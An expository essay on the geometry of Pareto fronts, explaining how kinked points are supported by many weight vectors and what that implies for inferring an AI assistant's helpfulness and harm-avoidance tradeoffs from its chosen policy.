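# Kinks in a Pareto front: what a choice that many weight vectors support commits an agent to

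## Pareto fronts, weights and the question a kink raises

Multi-objective optimization is the study of choices that involve several objectives, with no rule set in advance for combining them. *Convexlikeness and Supportedness in Quadratic Multiobjective Optimization* (Eichfelder, Kugelmann and Yıldırım, 2026) cites two typical cases, portfolio selection, where return competes with variance, and the planning of radiation therapy. In such problems, usually no single option is best on every objective. Instead there is a set of efficient options, the Pareto front, along which any gain on one objective worsens another.

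People often choose a point on the front by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. An observer who sees which option somebody chose can also work backwards to the weights that would have led there. Where the front curves smoothly, only one set of weights fits the choice. At a corner, or kink, a whole range of weights fits, and it is far from obvious what the observer can learn from the choice about whoever made it.

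### Three policies and two scores

Take an AI assistant with three policies to choose from, a policy being a complete way of responding to requests. Evaluators score each policy separately on two principles, helpfulness and harm avoidance, from 0 to 100, with higher better on both. The numbers are only for illustration:

- A = (20, 90), a policy that turns down most requests with any risk in them
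- B = (60, 80)
- C = (80, 40), a policy that answers nearly everything

The assistant uses B.

One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every principle and strictly higher on at least one. None of these three dominates another, since each step from A to B to C gains helpfulness and loses harm avoidance. A fourth policy D = (80, 30) would be a different matter, because C matches it on helpfulness and beats it on harm avoidance. An option is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, when nothing achievable dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of all score combinations with that property. (Much of the literature counts costs and minimizes them, so its inequalities point the other way. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, a collection of proofs for facts that the field mostly takes for granted, is one example.)

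The assistant can also mix policies by choosing one at random before each conversation. If it flips a fair coin and follows A on heads and B on tails, its average scores are (40, 85), the midpoint between A and B. Biased coins give the other points on the line segment from A to B, and a three-way lottery can reach any point of the triangle with corners A, B and C. That triangle is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Mixing A and C evenly gives (50, 65), and B beats that on both scores. With mixing, the front therefore consists of two straight edges, from A to B and from B to C, which meet at B.

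The same thing happens on a larger scale in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that the achievable score vectors form a convex polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, if policies may randomize. This relies on the scores being averages. If "harm avoidance" were scored by the worst thing the assistant ever does, a coin flip between A and C would score as badly as C, and mixing would not fill in the triangle.

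### The weighted sum

Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harm avoidance, with w anywhere from 0 to 1. The weighted sum of a policy is then

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harm avoidance.

For B at w = 0.5 this comes to 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 80 = 70. A few more values:

| w | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83 | 78 | 44 | A |
| 0.3 | 69 | 74 | 52 | B |
| 0.5 | 55 | 70 | 60 | B |
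| 0.6 | 48 | 68 | 64 | B |
| 0.9 | 27 | 62 | 76 | C |

Mixtures don't need separate rows, because a mixture's weighted sum is the average of the weighted sums of the options it combines. It can equal the highest of those sums but never exceed it.

A weight vector, here the pair (w, 1 − w), supports an achievable point when no other achievable point has a higher weighted sum. Three of the vectors in the table support B. The set of all weights that support B is its supporting set, which runs from w = 1/5 to w = 2/3. Bachtler calls this set the weight set component. These numbers are meaningful only relative to the scales of the scores. If the evaluators marked helpfulness out of 50 and left the harm avoidance scale unchanged, each helpfulness point would represent twice as much as before, and the same tradeoff would need a larger w.

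If the set of achievable score combinations is convex and closed (it includes its own boundary), every Pareto-optimal point has supporting weights, meaning that it maximizes some weighted sum of the scores with nonnegative weights. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) give this standard result in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, where the scores are the utilities of different people in a society. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* applies the same result to a single person torn between several values, where random mixing between life plans makes the set convex.

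The converse, that every optimum of a weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, is true when all the weights are strictly positive but can fail when one is zero. At w = 1, harm avoidance drops out of the sum and C ties with the hypothetical D at 80, so D maximizes the sum even though C dominates it. *Multi-objective Optimization*, a textbook appendix, allows zero weights but still counts every optimum of the weighted sum as Pareto-optimal. Che and colleagues handle zero weights by maximizing in rounds. They maximize with the zero weight first, then break the remaining ties with positive weights, which here would keep C and eliminate D.

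The convexity condition also matters. Suppose that the assistant could not mix policies and that its middle policy scored (50, 60) instead of (60, 80). Neither A nor C would dominate it, so it would still be efficient. But it matches or beats A's weighted sum only when w is at least 0.5, and C's only when w is at most 0.4, so no w supports it. If mixing is allowed again, the even mix of A and C scores (50, 65) and dominates the middle policy, which is then no longer efficient. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* gives an example of the same failure in a multi-armed bandit, a problem of repeated choice between fixed options. With deterministic policies, weighted sums miss some of the Pareto-optimal arms. Eichfelder and colleagues use a weaker requirement than convexity of the achievable set itself. In terms of scores to maximize, the set must become convex once one adds every point that is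 no better than some achievable point.

The theorem guarantees that B has a supporting weight vector, but it doesn't establish whether B has more than one. A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* described the relation as a many-to-one mapping from weights to Pareto-optimal policies. The table gives a small example, in which three different weight vectors lead to B.

### Smooth fronts, kinks and extreme points

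The shape of the front around a point determines how many weight vectors support it. If the assistant had a continuous dial instead of three separate policies, and its achievable scores filled a quarter disc of radius 100 centered at (0, 0), the front would be the curved rim. The point (60, 80) would lie on it, since 60² + 80² = 100², so the assistant could match B's scores exactly.

On this front, though, only one weight vector leads to (60, 80). All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and raising the sum slides the line outward until it just touches the disc. The radius to the point of contact is perpendicular to the line, so the best point lies in the direction (w, 1 − w) from the center. For (60, 80), that requires w/(1 − w) = 60/80, or w = 3/7, about 0.43. At w = 0.5, the best point is about (71, 71). Any change in the weights, however small, changes the scores.

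With the three original policies, a line touching the triangle at B can tilt one way until it lies along the edge from A to B, or the other way until it lies along the edge from B to C. At every angle in between, it touches the triangle only at B, so changing w from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't change the choice. The chosen scores are (60, 80) for both the triangle and the quarter disc, so an observer who knows only the scores can't tell whether they determine the weights or are consistent with many different ones. That depends on what else the assistant could have done. A and C both lie inside the quarter disc, so replacing the disc with the triangle removes alternatives to (60, 80) without adding any. The point is therefore still supported by w = 3/7, and now by many other values of w as well.

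A kink is a point of the front with more than one supporting weight vector. Spitkovsky and Weis (2017) set out the underlying geometry for a problem in physics in *Signatures of Quantum Phase Transitions from the Boundary of the Numerical Range*. A direction is normal to a convex set at a boundary point if it is perpendicular to a line (in higher dimensions, a plane) that touches the set there without cutting into it. All the normal directions at a point form its normal cone. They call a boundary point smooth if it has a single normal direction, and a corner if its normal cone has as many dimensions as the space. The supporting set, which contains the weight vectors that support the point, is the part of the normal cone with nonnegative entries, scaled so that the entries sum to 1.

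With two principles, every kink is a corner in this sense. With three or more, a kink can instead be like a point halfway along the ridge of a roof. A flat board resting there can tilt from one slope toward the other, but it cannot tilt along the ridge without cutting into the roof. Such a point has many supporting weight vectors, yet a slight change of the weights in the wrong direction moves the choice. A kink is called a "vertex" only when its supporting set has full dimension, so that weights inside the set can change slightly in any direction without moving the choice.

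An extreme point need not be a kink. An extreme point of a convex set is one that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set, so no mixture of other options can reproduce it. Every point on the rim of the quarter disc is extreme, because a straight segment between two points of a disc can touch the rim only at its ends. But the rim has no kinks, since each of its points has only one supporting weight vector. At the end (100, 0) that vector is w = 1, which is why the theorem has to allow zero weights. Spitkovsky and Weis also illustrate a less obvious case, in which a straight edge runs smoothly into a curved arc. The point where they join is extreme but has only one supporting line.

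A kink need not be an extreme point either. A point halfway along the roof ridge is a kink, but it lies between two others. For a polygon the two notions coincide. B is both extreme and a kink, while the mixture (40, 85) is neither, and only w = 1/5 supports it. People who work with a short list of options mostly see polygons, which may be why "extreme point" and "corner" are so often treated as synonyms. Bachtler's term "extreme-supported" for a point like B refers to its being extreme, which does not by itself establish that more than one weight vector supports it.

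### Which weights, if any

The assistant uses B, which is optimal at w = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. These weights represent quite different attitudes. At w = 0.3, a point of harm avoidance counts for more than twice as much as a point of helpfulness, while at w = 0.6 helpfulness counts for more. If all three weights fit the choice, which one is the agent (whoever or whatever does the choosing) committed to?

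One answer is that the weights are value commitments. *A fungibility theorem* treats the ratio of two weights as the rate at which the agent should be willing to trade one principle for the other. On this view, whoever chooses B has accepted some rate within the range and can be held to it elsewhere. The opposing answer is that choosing B commits the agent to none of the weights, because the mathematics would produce them for any efficient choice, however the agent arrived at it. A commenter under the same post made a similar objection, that if one first settles on an acceptable option and then works backwards to the weights, the real optimizing was over before the weights appeared.

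The question arises for AI systems because developers often train them with explicit weights. They score a language model's responses with several reward models, each trained to approximate human judgments of one quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and then optimize a weighted combination of the scores. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) studies this setup and builds on the observation that a policy optimized for one weight vector can be near-optimal for many others. This does not establish that real fronts have kinks, because near-optimal is weaker than optimal, but it suggests that a model's scores only roughly indicate the reward weights used to train it.

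Predicting behavior from weights isn't straightforward either. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, asks for the weights (0.75, 0.25), and gets a policy that behaves differently from what they had in mind. Among the three policies above, those weights select C, whose harm avoidance is half that of B. Their training objective can also include a penalty for diverging from a reference model, and with that penalty the trained policy need not maximize the plain weighted sum.

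If we ignore the penalty, two developers could train on the same pair of reward models, one with w = 0.3 and the other with w = 0.6, and both end up with B. The second developer gave helpfulness twice the weight the first did, but nobody could tell the two assistants apart by measuring their helpfulness and harm avoidance.

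## How to find every weight vector that supports the chosen behavior

An observer who knows the scores of A, B and C can work out exactly which weights lead to B by comparing B with each alternative separately. Each comparison gives an inequality for w, and the weights that satisfy all the inequalities form B's supporting set.

### One inequality for each rival

B's weighted sum is at least as high as A's when

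60w + 80(1 − w) ≥ 20w + 90(1 − w).

Collecting terms gives 40w ≥ 10(1 − w). Once weighted, the 40 points of helpfulness that B gains over A must count at least as much as the 10 points of harm avoidance it gives up. The inequality simplifies to 50w ≥ 10, so w must be at least 0.2.

The comparison with C works the same way:

60w + 80(1 − w) ≥ 80w + 40(1 − w),

which gives 40(1 − w) ≥ 20w, so w can be at most 2/3. Both conditions hold from w = 0.2 to w = 2/3, and that interval is B's supporting set.

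A does at least as well as B when w ≤ 0.2, and at least as well as C when w ≤ 5/11, or about 0.45. Both conditions must hold, so A's range runs from 0 to 0.2. C does at least as well as B when w ≥ 2/3 and at least as well as A when w ≥ 5/11, so its range runs from 2/3 to 1.

With any number of principles, each rival contributes one inequality of the same form. An observer subtracts the rival's score from the chosen option's score on every principle, multiplies each difference by that principle's weight, and requires the total to be at least zero. Bachtler proves that only the extreme points need to be included, since a mixture never scores higher than the best of its parts. An observer who can't tell which rivals are extreme can include all of them, because the extra inequalities don't change the range of weights. Leaving out an extreme rival can make that range too wide.

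### Three principles

With three principles, the possible weight vectors fill a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose an agent picks a generalist policy with scores (6, 6, 6) over three specialists with scores (9, 4, 4), (4, 9, 4) and (4, 4, 9).

The generalist's weighted sum is always 6, since the weights add up to 1. The first specialist's is 9w₁ + 4w₂ + 4w₃, which equals 4 + 5w₁ because w₂ + w₃ = 1 − w₁. This is at most 6 when w₁ ≤ 0.4. The other two comparisons give w₂ ≤ 0.4 and w₃ ≤ 0.4.

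If two of the weights are 0.4, the third is 0.2. The supporting set is therefore a smaller triangle with corners (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Its sides are one fifth as long as those of the full triangle, so it covers 1/25, or 4%, of all weight vectors. The other 96% is made up of three regions of 32%, each supporting one specialist.

That 4% is sensitive to the scores. If the generalist scored 6.5 on every principle, each weight could go up to 0.5 and the set would cover 25% of the triangle. If it scored 17/3 (about 5.67), the same as an even mix of the specialists, each weight could be at most 1/3, so only (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would remain.

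The set is hard to draw with four or more principles, but a linear program, which optimizes a linear expression under linear inequalities, can find the lowest and highest value of each weight. For the generalist, each weight runs from 0.2 to 0.4. But the weights can't be chosen independently within these ranges. If one weight is 0.2, the other two must both be 0.4.

### How the supporting sets fit together

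In *A Recursive Algorithm for Finding All Nondominated Extreme Points*, Przybylski, Gandibleux and Ehrgott (2010) searched for extreme points in integer programs (optimization problems with whole-number variables) using how the sets of weight vectors supporting each point divide up the weights. Bachtler proves their structural results more generally, assuming only that every weighted sum has an optimum and that the achievable scores, together with their mixtures and everything worse, form a closed set.

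Every supporting set is convex. If w = 0.3 and w = 0.6 both support B, then so does every weight in between, and you don't need to check those separately. This is because each inequality is linear, so it makes a straight cut through the space of weights, and straight cuts can't leave a hole or a dent in the region that remains.

Other rules for combining scores don't have this property. In *Analysis of the weighted Tchebycheff weight set decomposition*, Helfrich, Perini and colleagues (2023) study a rule that minimizes the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. In one of their examples, an option with costs (3, 1, 2) is optimal at the weights (0.24, 0.72, 0.04) and (0.24, 0.46, 0.30), but another option beats it at the weights halfway between them.

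Together, the supporting sets of the extreme points also cover all the weights, as the ranges of A, B and C cover everything from 0 to 1. Where two sets meet, they share a face, which is a corner, a side or a higher-dimensional counterpart. A and B share the single weight w = 0.2. The generalist and the first specialist share a whole side of the small triangle, from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Przybylski, Gandibleux and Ehrgott define two extreme points as adjacent when their supporting sets share a face with one dimension fewer than the full set of weights. By that definition, the generalist is adjacent to all three specialists, while A and C are not adjacent to each other.

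If there are only finitely many extreme points, a point's supporting set has full dimension exactly when the point is extreme, so every efficient extreme point on a finite menu is a vertex. This can fail when there are infinitely many extreme points. For example, the rim of the quarter disc has extreme points but no kinks.

### Ridges, ends and dents

A mixture reaches the highest weighted sum only if every option in it does, so its supporting set is the intersection of those options' supporting sets. For an even mix of A and B, that set contains only w = 0.2.

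With three principles, a mix of two behaviors can have more than one supporting weight vector. An even mix of the generalist and the first specialist scores (7.5, 5, 5), and its supporting set is the whole side that their two supporting sets share. On that side, w₁ is fixed at 0.4 while w₂ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The mix is a kink like the point on the roof ridge, with infinitely many supporting weight vectors and one direction in which the weights can't move. Its supporting set still covers 0% of the triangle, because a line segment has no area. A point with a reported share of 0% can therefore have more than one supporting weight vector, so it's safer to report the corners of the set as well.

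The ranges of A and C each reach an end of the scale, where one weight is zero. A dominated policy can be optimal there, as the hypothetical D was at w = 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that such an optimum is still weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is strictly better on every principle. Bachtler nevertheless includes the zero weights, so that the set of weights contains its own boundary, and shows that this causes few problems, because any weight vector that supports a dominated point also supports every point that dominates it.

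Könen and Stiglmayr (2025) point out in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* that researchers have disagreed about whether an efficient point counts as "supported" if every weight vector that supports it contains a zero. They propose to call such a point weakly supported. Suppose an agent can't mix policies and chooses one that scores (4, 4, 5) on three principles over others that score (10, 0, 5) and (0, 10, 5). The choice is efficient, but only the weight vector (0, 0, 1) supports it. An observer who inferred the agent's weights from this choice would conclude that the agent ignores the first two principles, although the chosen policy is the only one that does tolerably well on both.

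Mixing removes this problem when the menu is finite. An even mix of the two rivals scores (5, 5, 5), which dominates (4, 4, 5). More generally, *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) proves that every Pareto-optimal point of a polytope has a supporting weight vector with no zeros.

An agent that always puts harm avoidance first, and considers helpfulness only to break ties, would choose A, which is at one end of the front. Bachtler shows that strict priorities always lead to an extreme point. On a finite menu, the weights that support an extreme point form a full-dimensional set, which for A extends up to w = 0.2. So a wide range of weights can support an agent's choice even if the agent never weighs one principle against another.

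For a point in a dent of the front, the inequalities contradict one another. The middle policy with scores (50, 60) needed w ≥ 0.5 to match A and w ≤ 0.4 to match C. With three principles, the contradiction can be harder to spot. If the generalist scored only 5.5 on each principle and mixing were impossible, each specialist would limit one weight to at most 0.3. The three weights could then total at most 0.9, but they have to add up to 1. Könen and Stiglmayr note that in combinatorial problems, where the options are discrete, unsupported efficient points typically outnumber supported ones. An empty supporting set is therefore a normal result if the agent can't mix, and it doesn't mean that the choice was inefficient.

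### Corner weights: searching without a list of policies

Real problems rarely have a complete list of rival behaviors. In reinforcement learning, even a toy problem with 10 situations and 4 possible actions in each has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. But a learning algorithm can find a best policy for any one weight vector, because fixing the weights turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward.

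The aim is then to find a convex coverage set, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines as a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every weight vector. In the running example, this set is A, B and C. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method for finding it called optimistic linear support, which carefully chooses the weight vector to solve for next.

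Suppose nobody knows about B yet. Solving at w = 0 gives A, and solving at w = 1 gives C. As w increases, A's weighted sum falls along the line 90 − 70w, while C's rises along 40 + 40w. The higher of the two lines at each w forms a V with its corner at w = 5/11. This is a corner weight, a weight at which the best known policy changes. The algorithm solves the problem there and finds B, which scores about 70.9, compared with about 58.2 for both A and C.

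B's line, 80 − 20w, cuts off the old corner and makes two new ones, at w = 0.2 and w = 2/3. The algorithm solves the problem at each new corner, finds no better policy, and stops. It has then solved five problems and found all three policies and the boundaries between their supporting sets.

It can stop at that point because the best achievable weighted sum is a convex function of w. Between any two weights, that sum never rises above the straight line joining its values at those weights. B's weighted sum is 76 at w = 0.2 and about 66.7 at w = 2/3. If no policy does better at those two weights, none does better between them, including policies that nobody has listed. For the same reason, corner weights are the natural weights to check next. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a theorem by Diederik Roijers that the largest possible improvement over the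 known policies is at a corner weight.

For two objectives, optimization researchers had been using the same idea since the late 1970s. *A Simple and Efficient Dichotomic Search Algorithm* (Przybylski, Klamroth and Lacour, 2019) describes the method, which draws a line between two known points and uses the weight vector perpendicular to it. A and C differ by 60 points of helpfulness and 50 of harm avoidance, so the weights on helpfulness and harm avoidance are in the ratio 50 to 60, which again gives w = 5/11.

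With three objectives, the obvious extension of this method can fail. Przybylski, Klamroth and Lacour give an example in which minimizing each of three costs separately gives the points (11, 11, 14), (15, 9, 17) and (19, 14, 10). The direction perpendicular to the plane through these points is (1, −40, −28), which has mixed signs, so it can't serve as a weight vector. A search that relies on it misses the point (13, 16, 11), which minimizing the weighted sum with weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) would find.

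Corner-weight methods avoid this by tracking the whole upper surface. After each new policy, the algorithm in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) deletes the corners that the policy makes obsolete and computes their replacements. The search also always ends if the problem has finitely many states and actions. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves this for a related algorithm by showing that finitely many deterministic policies can produce only finitely many corners and that the algorithm never solves at the same corner twice.

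These guarantees assume that the learner finds a best policy, or one close enough, at each weight. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies the method with neural networks, which may not reach the optimum. The 2016 paper states that deep reinforcement learning gives no upper bound on how far the policies found are from the true coverage set. A weight range computed from trained networks is therefore relative to the policies that training found, and a better policy could shrink it.

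### If the choice only has to be nearly optimal

Because real agents and training methods rarely reach an exact optimum, an observer may want to allow for a small shortfall. Suppose B's weighted sum may be up to 2 points below the best available. The two comparisons become

40w − 10(1 − w) ≥ −2, which gives w ≥ 0.16, and

40(1 − w) − 20w ≥ −2, which gives w ≤ 0.7.

B's range widens from 0.2–0.667 to 0.16–0.7. With the same tolerance, A is acceptable up to w = 0.24, so A's range now overlaps B's. An observer couldn't predict which of the two the agent would choose at any weight from 0.16 to 0.24. At w = 0.22, for example, B's weighted sum is one point higher than A's, but the agent could still choose A.

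Tolerance matters far more on a smooth front. On the quarter disc, only w = 3/7 supports (60, 80). If its weighted score may fall 2 points short of the maximum, any w from about 0.30 to 0.55 is acceptable. A wide range of near-supporting weights is therefore not evidence of a kink, and any report of a range should include the tolerance used.

### Small portfolios of language models

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring these ranges in language models. Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), looks for a small set of models that together serve every weight vector. It starts with a grid of weight vectors and trains a model at one of them. It then uses the convexity of the best achievable sum to calculate an upper limit on that sum at the others. As long as the existing models fall too far short of the limit at any weight vector, it trains a new model at the one with the largest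 gap. At the end, it discards the models that the others make redundant.

For every weight vector, at least one model in the portfolio is guaranteed to reach a fraction 1 − ε of the best value, minus a fixed amount δ. With d reward functions and precision settings μ and α, ε is at most 2μ and the portfolio contains at most d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/α))^(d − 1) models. This worst-case limit is loose. For d = 2, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows about 556 models.

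In the experiments, far fewer were enough. Kim and colleagues ran four tasks:

- RLVR-GSM, mathematics problems with rewards for brevity and helpfulness, for which they fully fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model
- Safety Alignment, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness
- Helpful Assistants, which adds a reward for humor to those two
- HelpSteer, for which they selected 4 of 19 available rewards and trained lightweight adapters for the Qwen model

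In the two middle tasks they trained nothing new. They combined existing single-reward models while generating text, so "solving" a weight vector meant running that combination. They compared PALM with portfolios of the same size at evenly spaced and at random weights, and measured the gap at between 20 and 200 held-out weight vectors per task. The gap is the percentage by which the portfolio's best model falls short of a model optimized for that particular weight vector. These are the worst gaps for the largest portfolio in each task:

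| Task | Grid size | Weight vectors solved | Models kept | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR-GSM | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety Alignment | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Helpful Assistants | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

The comparison somewhat favors PALM, which solved more weight vectors than it kept, while the two baselines solved only as many as they kept. Kim and colleagues also tried an evenly spaced grid with PALM's search and pruning. With four models on Safety Alignment, the grid did as well as PALM but required solving 12 weight vectors instead of 8. On HelpSteer, PALM's worst gap with five models ranged from 5.5% to 8.0% across three random training seeds. In every case, the benchmark is the best result that the same training or decoding method achieved, which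 may not be the true optimum.

In one example from Safety Alignment, the model was asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. It gave almost the same answer at the weights (0.5, 0.5) as at (0, 1), which was that it isn't wrong. At about (0.70, 0.30), it answered that people generally consider it wrong. Equal steps in the weights don't produce equal steps in behavior, at least for this prompt.

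On the quarter disc, which has no kinks, four well-chosen policies are enough to stay within 2 points of the best at every weight. The small portfolios in the table therefore don't show that the fronts of language models are full of kinks. The results do suggest that a model's scores only roughly indicate the weights behind it.

### Changing the units changes the width

B's range covers about 47% of all weights. Helfrich and colleagues describe an option with a comparatively large supporting set as more robust to changes in preferences, but the size of the set depends on the units of the scores.

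Suppose that the evaluators keep helpfulness on its scale from 0 to 100 but score harm avoidance from 0 to 1. The policies become A = (20, 0.9), B = (60, 0.8) and C = (80, 0.4). Nothing about their behavior has changed, but the inequalities now read

40w ≥ 0.1(1 − w), which gives w ≥ 0.0025, and

0.4(1 − w) ≥ 20w, which gives w ≤ 0.0196.

B's range has shrunk from 47% of all weights to less than 2%, while C's has grown from the top third to about 98%. The generalist's triangle is just as unstable. Dividing the third principle's scores by ten cuts the triangle's share of the weights from 4% to about 0.7%.

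The ratio of the two weights, w/(1 − w), is more informative. For B, it runs from 0.25 to 2 in the original units and from 0.0025 to 0.02 in the new ones. The largest ratio is 8 times the smallest in both cases, and this holds under any change of units because the change multiplies both ends by the same factor. The two ends are also the tradeoff rates along the two edges that meet at B. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), a paper on controllers that repeatedly plan ahead, works with such ratios from the start by fixing the weight on performance at 1 and letting the others vary.

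Moving the zero point of a score doesn't affect the exact range, because the inequalities use only differences between scores. The effect of a fixed tolerance depends on the units. For example, with harm avoidance scored from 0 to 1, allowing B to fall 2 points short gives a range from 0 to about 0.12, so the lower limit disappears. A percentage tolerance such as ε still works after a change of units, but not after a shift of the zero point, because adding the same positive constant to every score makes any given shortfall a smaller percentage of the total.

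The meaning of a weight depends on the units of the reward it multiplies. On the mathematics task, raw helpfulness scores ran from about −25 to 11 and raw brevity scores from 0 to 0.73, so Kim and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1. Equal weights on the rescaled rewards correspond to weights of about 0.02 on raw helpfulness and 0.98 on raw brevity. Someone who saw only the raw weights might conclude that the developers cared almost only about short answers.

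## How to read the tradeoff rates on each side of a kink

The weight ratios that support B run from 0.25 to 2, and each end is the local tradeoff rate for changing the assistant's behavior in one direction from B. Moving from B to C gains 20 points of helpfulness and loses 40 points of harm avoidance, or 2 points of harm avoidance lost per point of helpfulness gained. Moving from B to A loses 40 points of helpfulness and gains only 10 points of harm avoidance, or 0.25 points of harm avoidance gained per point of helpfulness lost. Each rate applies only in its own direction, so using the rate of 2 for the move to A would overstate the gain in harm avoidance by a factor of eight.

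If the assistant can mix policies, small moves away from B have the same rates as the full jumps to A and C. If it follows C in one conversation out of ten and B in the rest, its average scores are (62, 76), so it gains 2 points of helpfulness and loses 4 of harm avoidance. With A in place of C, the averages are (56, 81), so it loses 4 points of helpfulness and gains 1 of harm avoidance. An assistant that can't mix policies can only make the full jumps, and the two rates are then averages over those jumps.

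### Why the two rates are the ends of the weight range

Let f(h) be the highest harm avoidance available with helpfulness of at least h. For each extra point of helpfulness, f falls by 0.25 between A and B and by 2 between B and C. At B, where h = 60, f therefore has no ordinary derivative, but it has one-sided derivatives of −0.25 from the left and −2 from the right.

Along the front, the weighted sum is w × h + (1 − w) × f(h). B maximizes it if no small step in either direction raises it:

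- A step to the right changes the sum by w − 2(1 − w) per point of helpfulness. This is zero or negative when w/(1 − w) is at most 2.
- A step to the left changes it by −w + 0.25(1 − w) per point. This is zero or negative when w/(1 − w) is at least 0.25.

The supporting weights are exactly those whose ratio lies between the two rates. Checking small steps is enough because mixing makes f concave, so each further point of helpfulness requires giving up at least as much of the other objective as the one before. If the first small step isn't worth taking, a longer one in the same direction isn't either. Concavity also guarantees that the other objective's rate of loss as helpfulness rises is never below its rate of recovery as helpfulness falls, so the range can't be empty.

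On the quarter disc, both one-sided derivatives at (60, 80) are −0.75, so there is a single tradeoff ratio, 0.75, and a single supporting weight, w = 3/7.

Software that estimates slopes numerically can hide the difference between the two cases. A common method compares the points one step to either side. At B, it would compare 80.25 (at h = 59) with 78 (at h = 61) and report a slope of −1.125, but no available move from B has that rate. Computing the slope on each side separately takes no extra work and shows the kink.

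### What the options allow and what the agent would accept

Economists distinguish two rates that are easy to confuse. The marginal rate of transformation is how much harm avoidance the assistant must give up to get another point of helpfulness. It depends only on the available options, so it is the same for any agent choosing among them. The marginal rate of substitution is how much harm avoidance the assistant could lose in exchange for another point of helpfulness and be no worse off by its own values.

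On a smooth front, the tradeoff rate an agent would accept at its best point usually equals the rate the front offers there. At (60, 80) on the quarter disc, gaining another point of helpfulness means giving up about 0.75 points of harm avoidance. An agent willing to give up 1 point would have moved toward more helpfulness, and an agent willing to give up only 0.5 would have moved toward less. An observer can therefore usually infer the rate the agent would accept by measuring the slope of the front at the chosen point.

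At B, however, the two rates of transformation are only bounds on the agent's rate of substitution, not estimates of it. An agent willing to give up more than 2 points of harm avoidance for a point of helpfulness would have moved toward C. An agent for whom a point of helpfulness was worth less than 0.25 points of harm avoidance would have moved toward A. Agents with rates of 0.3, 1 and 1.9 would all stay at B. Someone who reports that the assistant "gives up 2 points of harm avoidance per point of helpfulness" is describing an exchange the assistant could have made but didn't.

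The trading rate in *A fungibility theorem* is a rate of substitution. If we read the weights this way, B's range is the range of attitudes the agent could have, and the slopes of the two edges only set its limits.

An agent's preferences can also have a kink. Suppose an agent would give up at most 0.5 points of harm avoidance to gain a point of helpfulness, but would want at least 1.5 points in return for losing one. It has no single rate of substitution. Its choice of B shows only that it would give up no more than 2 points of harm avoidance to gain a point of helpfulness and would want no less than 0.25 for losing one. The same agent could also settle at (60, 80) on the quarter disc, since the rate there, 0.75, lies between 0.5 and 1.5. So you can infer a single rate from a choice on a smooth front only if the agent's preferences are also smooth at that point.

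### A rate for every direction

With two principles, there are two directions to move along the front from a given point, but with three or more there are infinitely many, each with its own tradeoff rate.

Take the generalist with scores (6, 6, 6) and its three specialist rivals. For any small change in the first two scores, one can ask how well the third score can do. The answer comes from the supporting weights. Each supporting weight vector limits how high the third score can go, and the tightest limit applies. If the first two scores change by d₁ and d₂, the best possible change in the third is the lowest value of

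−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)/w₃

among the supporting weights. The lowest value always occurs at a corner of the supporting set, so there are only three candidates to check: (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

| Change in the first two scores | Best change in the third, per point | Sum of the single-score rates |
|---|---|---|
| First up, second fixed | −2 | |
| First down, second fixed | +0.5 | |
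| Both up | −4 | −4 |
| First up, second down | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both down | +1.5 | +1 |

The last column shows the result of computing a rate for each score separately and adding them. Raising the first score lowers the third by 2 points, and by symmetry lowering the second raises the third by 0.5, which adds up to a loss of 1.5 points. The actual loss is 0.5, because the separate rates rely on different corners of the supporting set, while an actual move has to satisfy all the weight vectors at once. Adding single-score rates can overstate the loss from a change but never understate it.

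The rates also stop applying at different distances. The agent can raise the first score alone by a full point, to (7, 6, 4), while the third score falls by 2. If it raises the first two scores together, it reaches the edge of the front after half a point on each, at (6.5, 6.5, 4).

### Rates on efficiency frontiers

Analysts routinely have to deal with such kinks in data envelopment analysis, a method for comparing organizations, such as hospitals or power plants, by the inputs they use and the outputs they produce. They build a frontier from the observed organizations and mixtures of them, so the frontier has flat pieces and kinks. The kinks are at the extreme efficient organizations, which are often the ones analysts most want to study.

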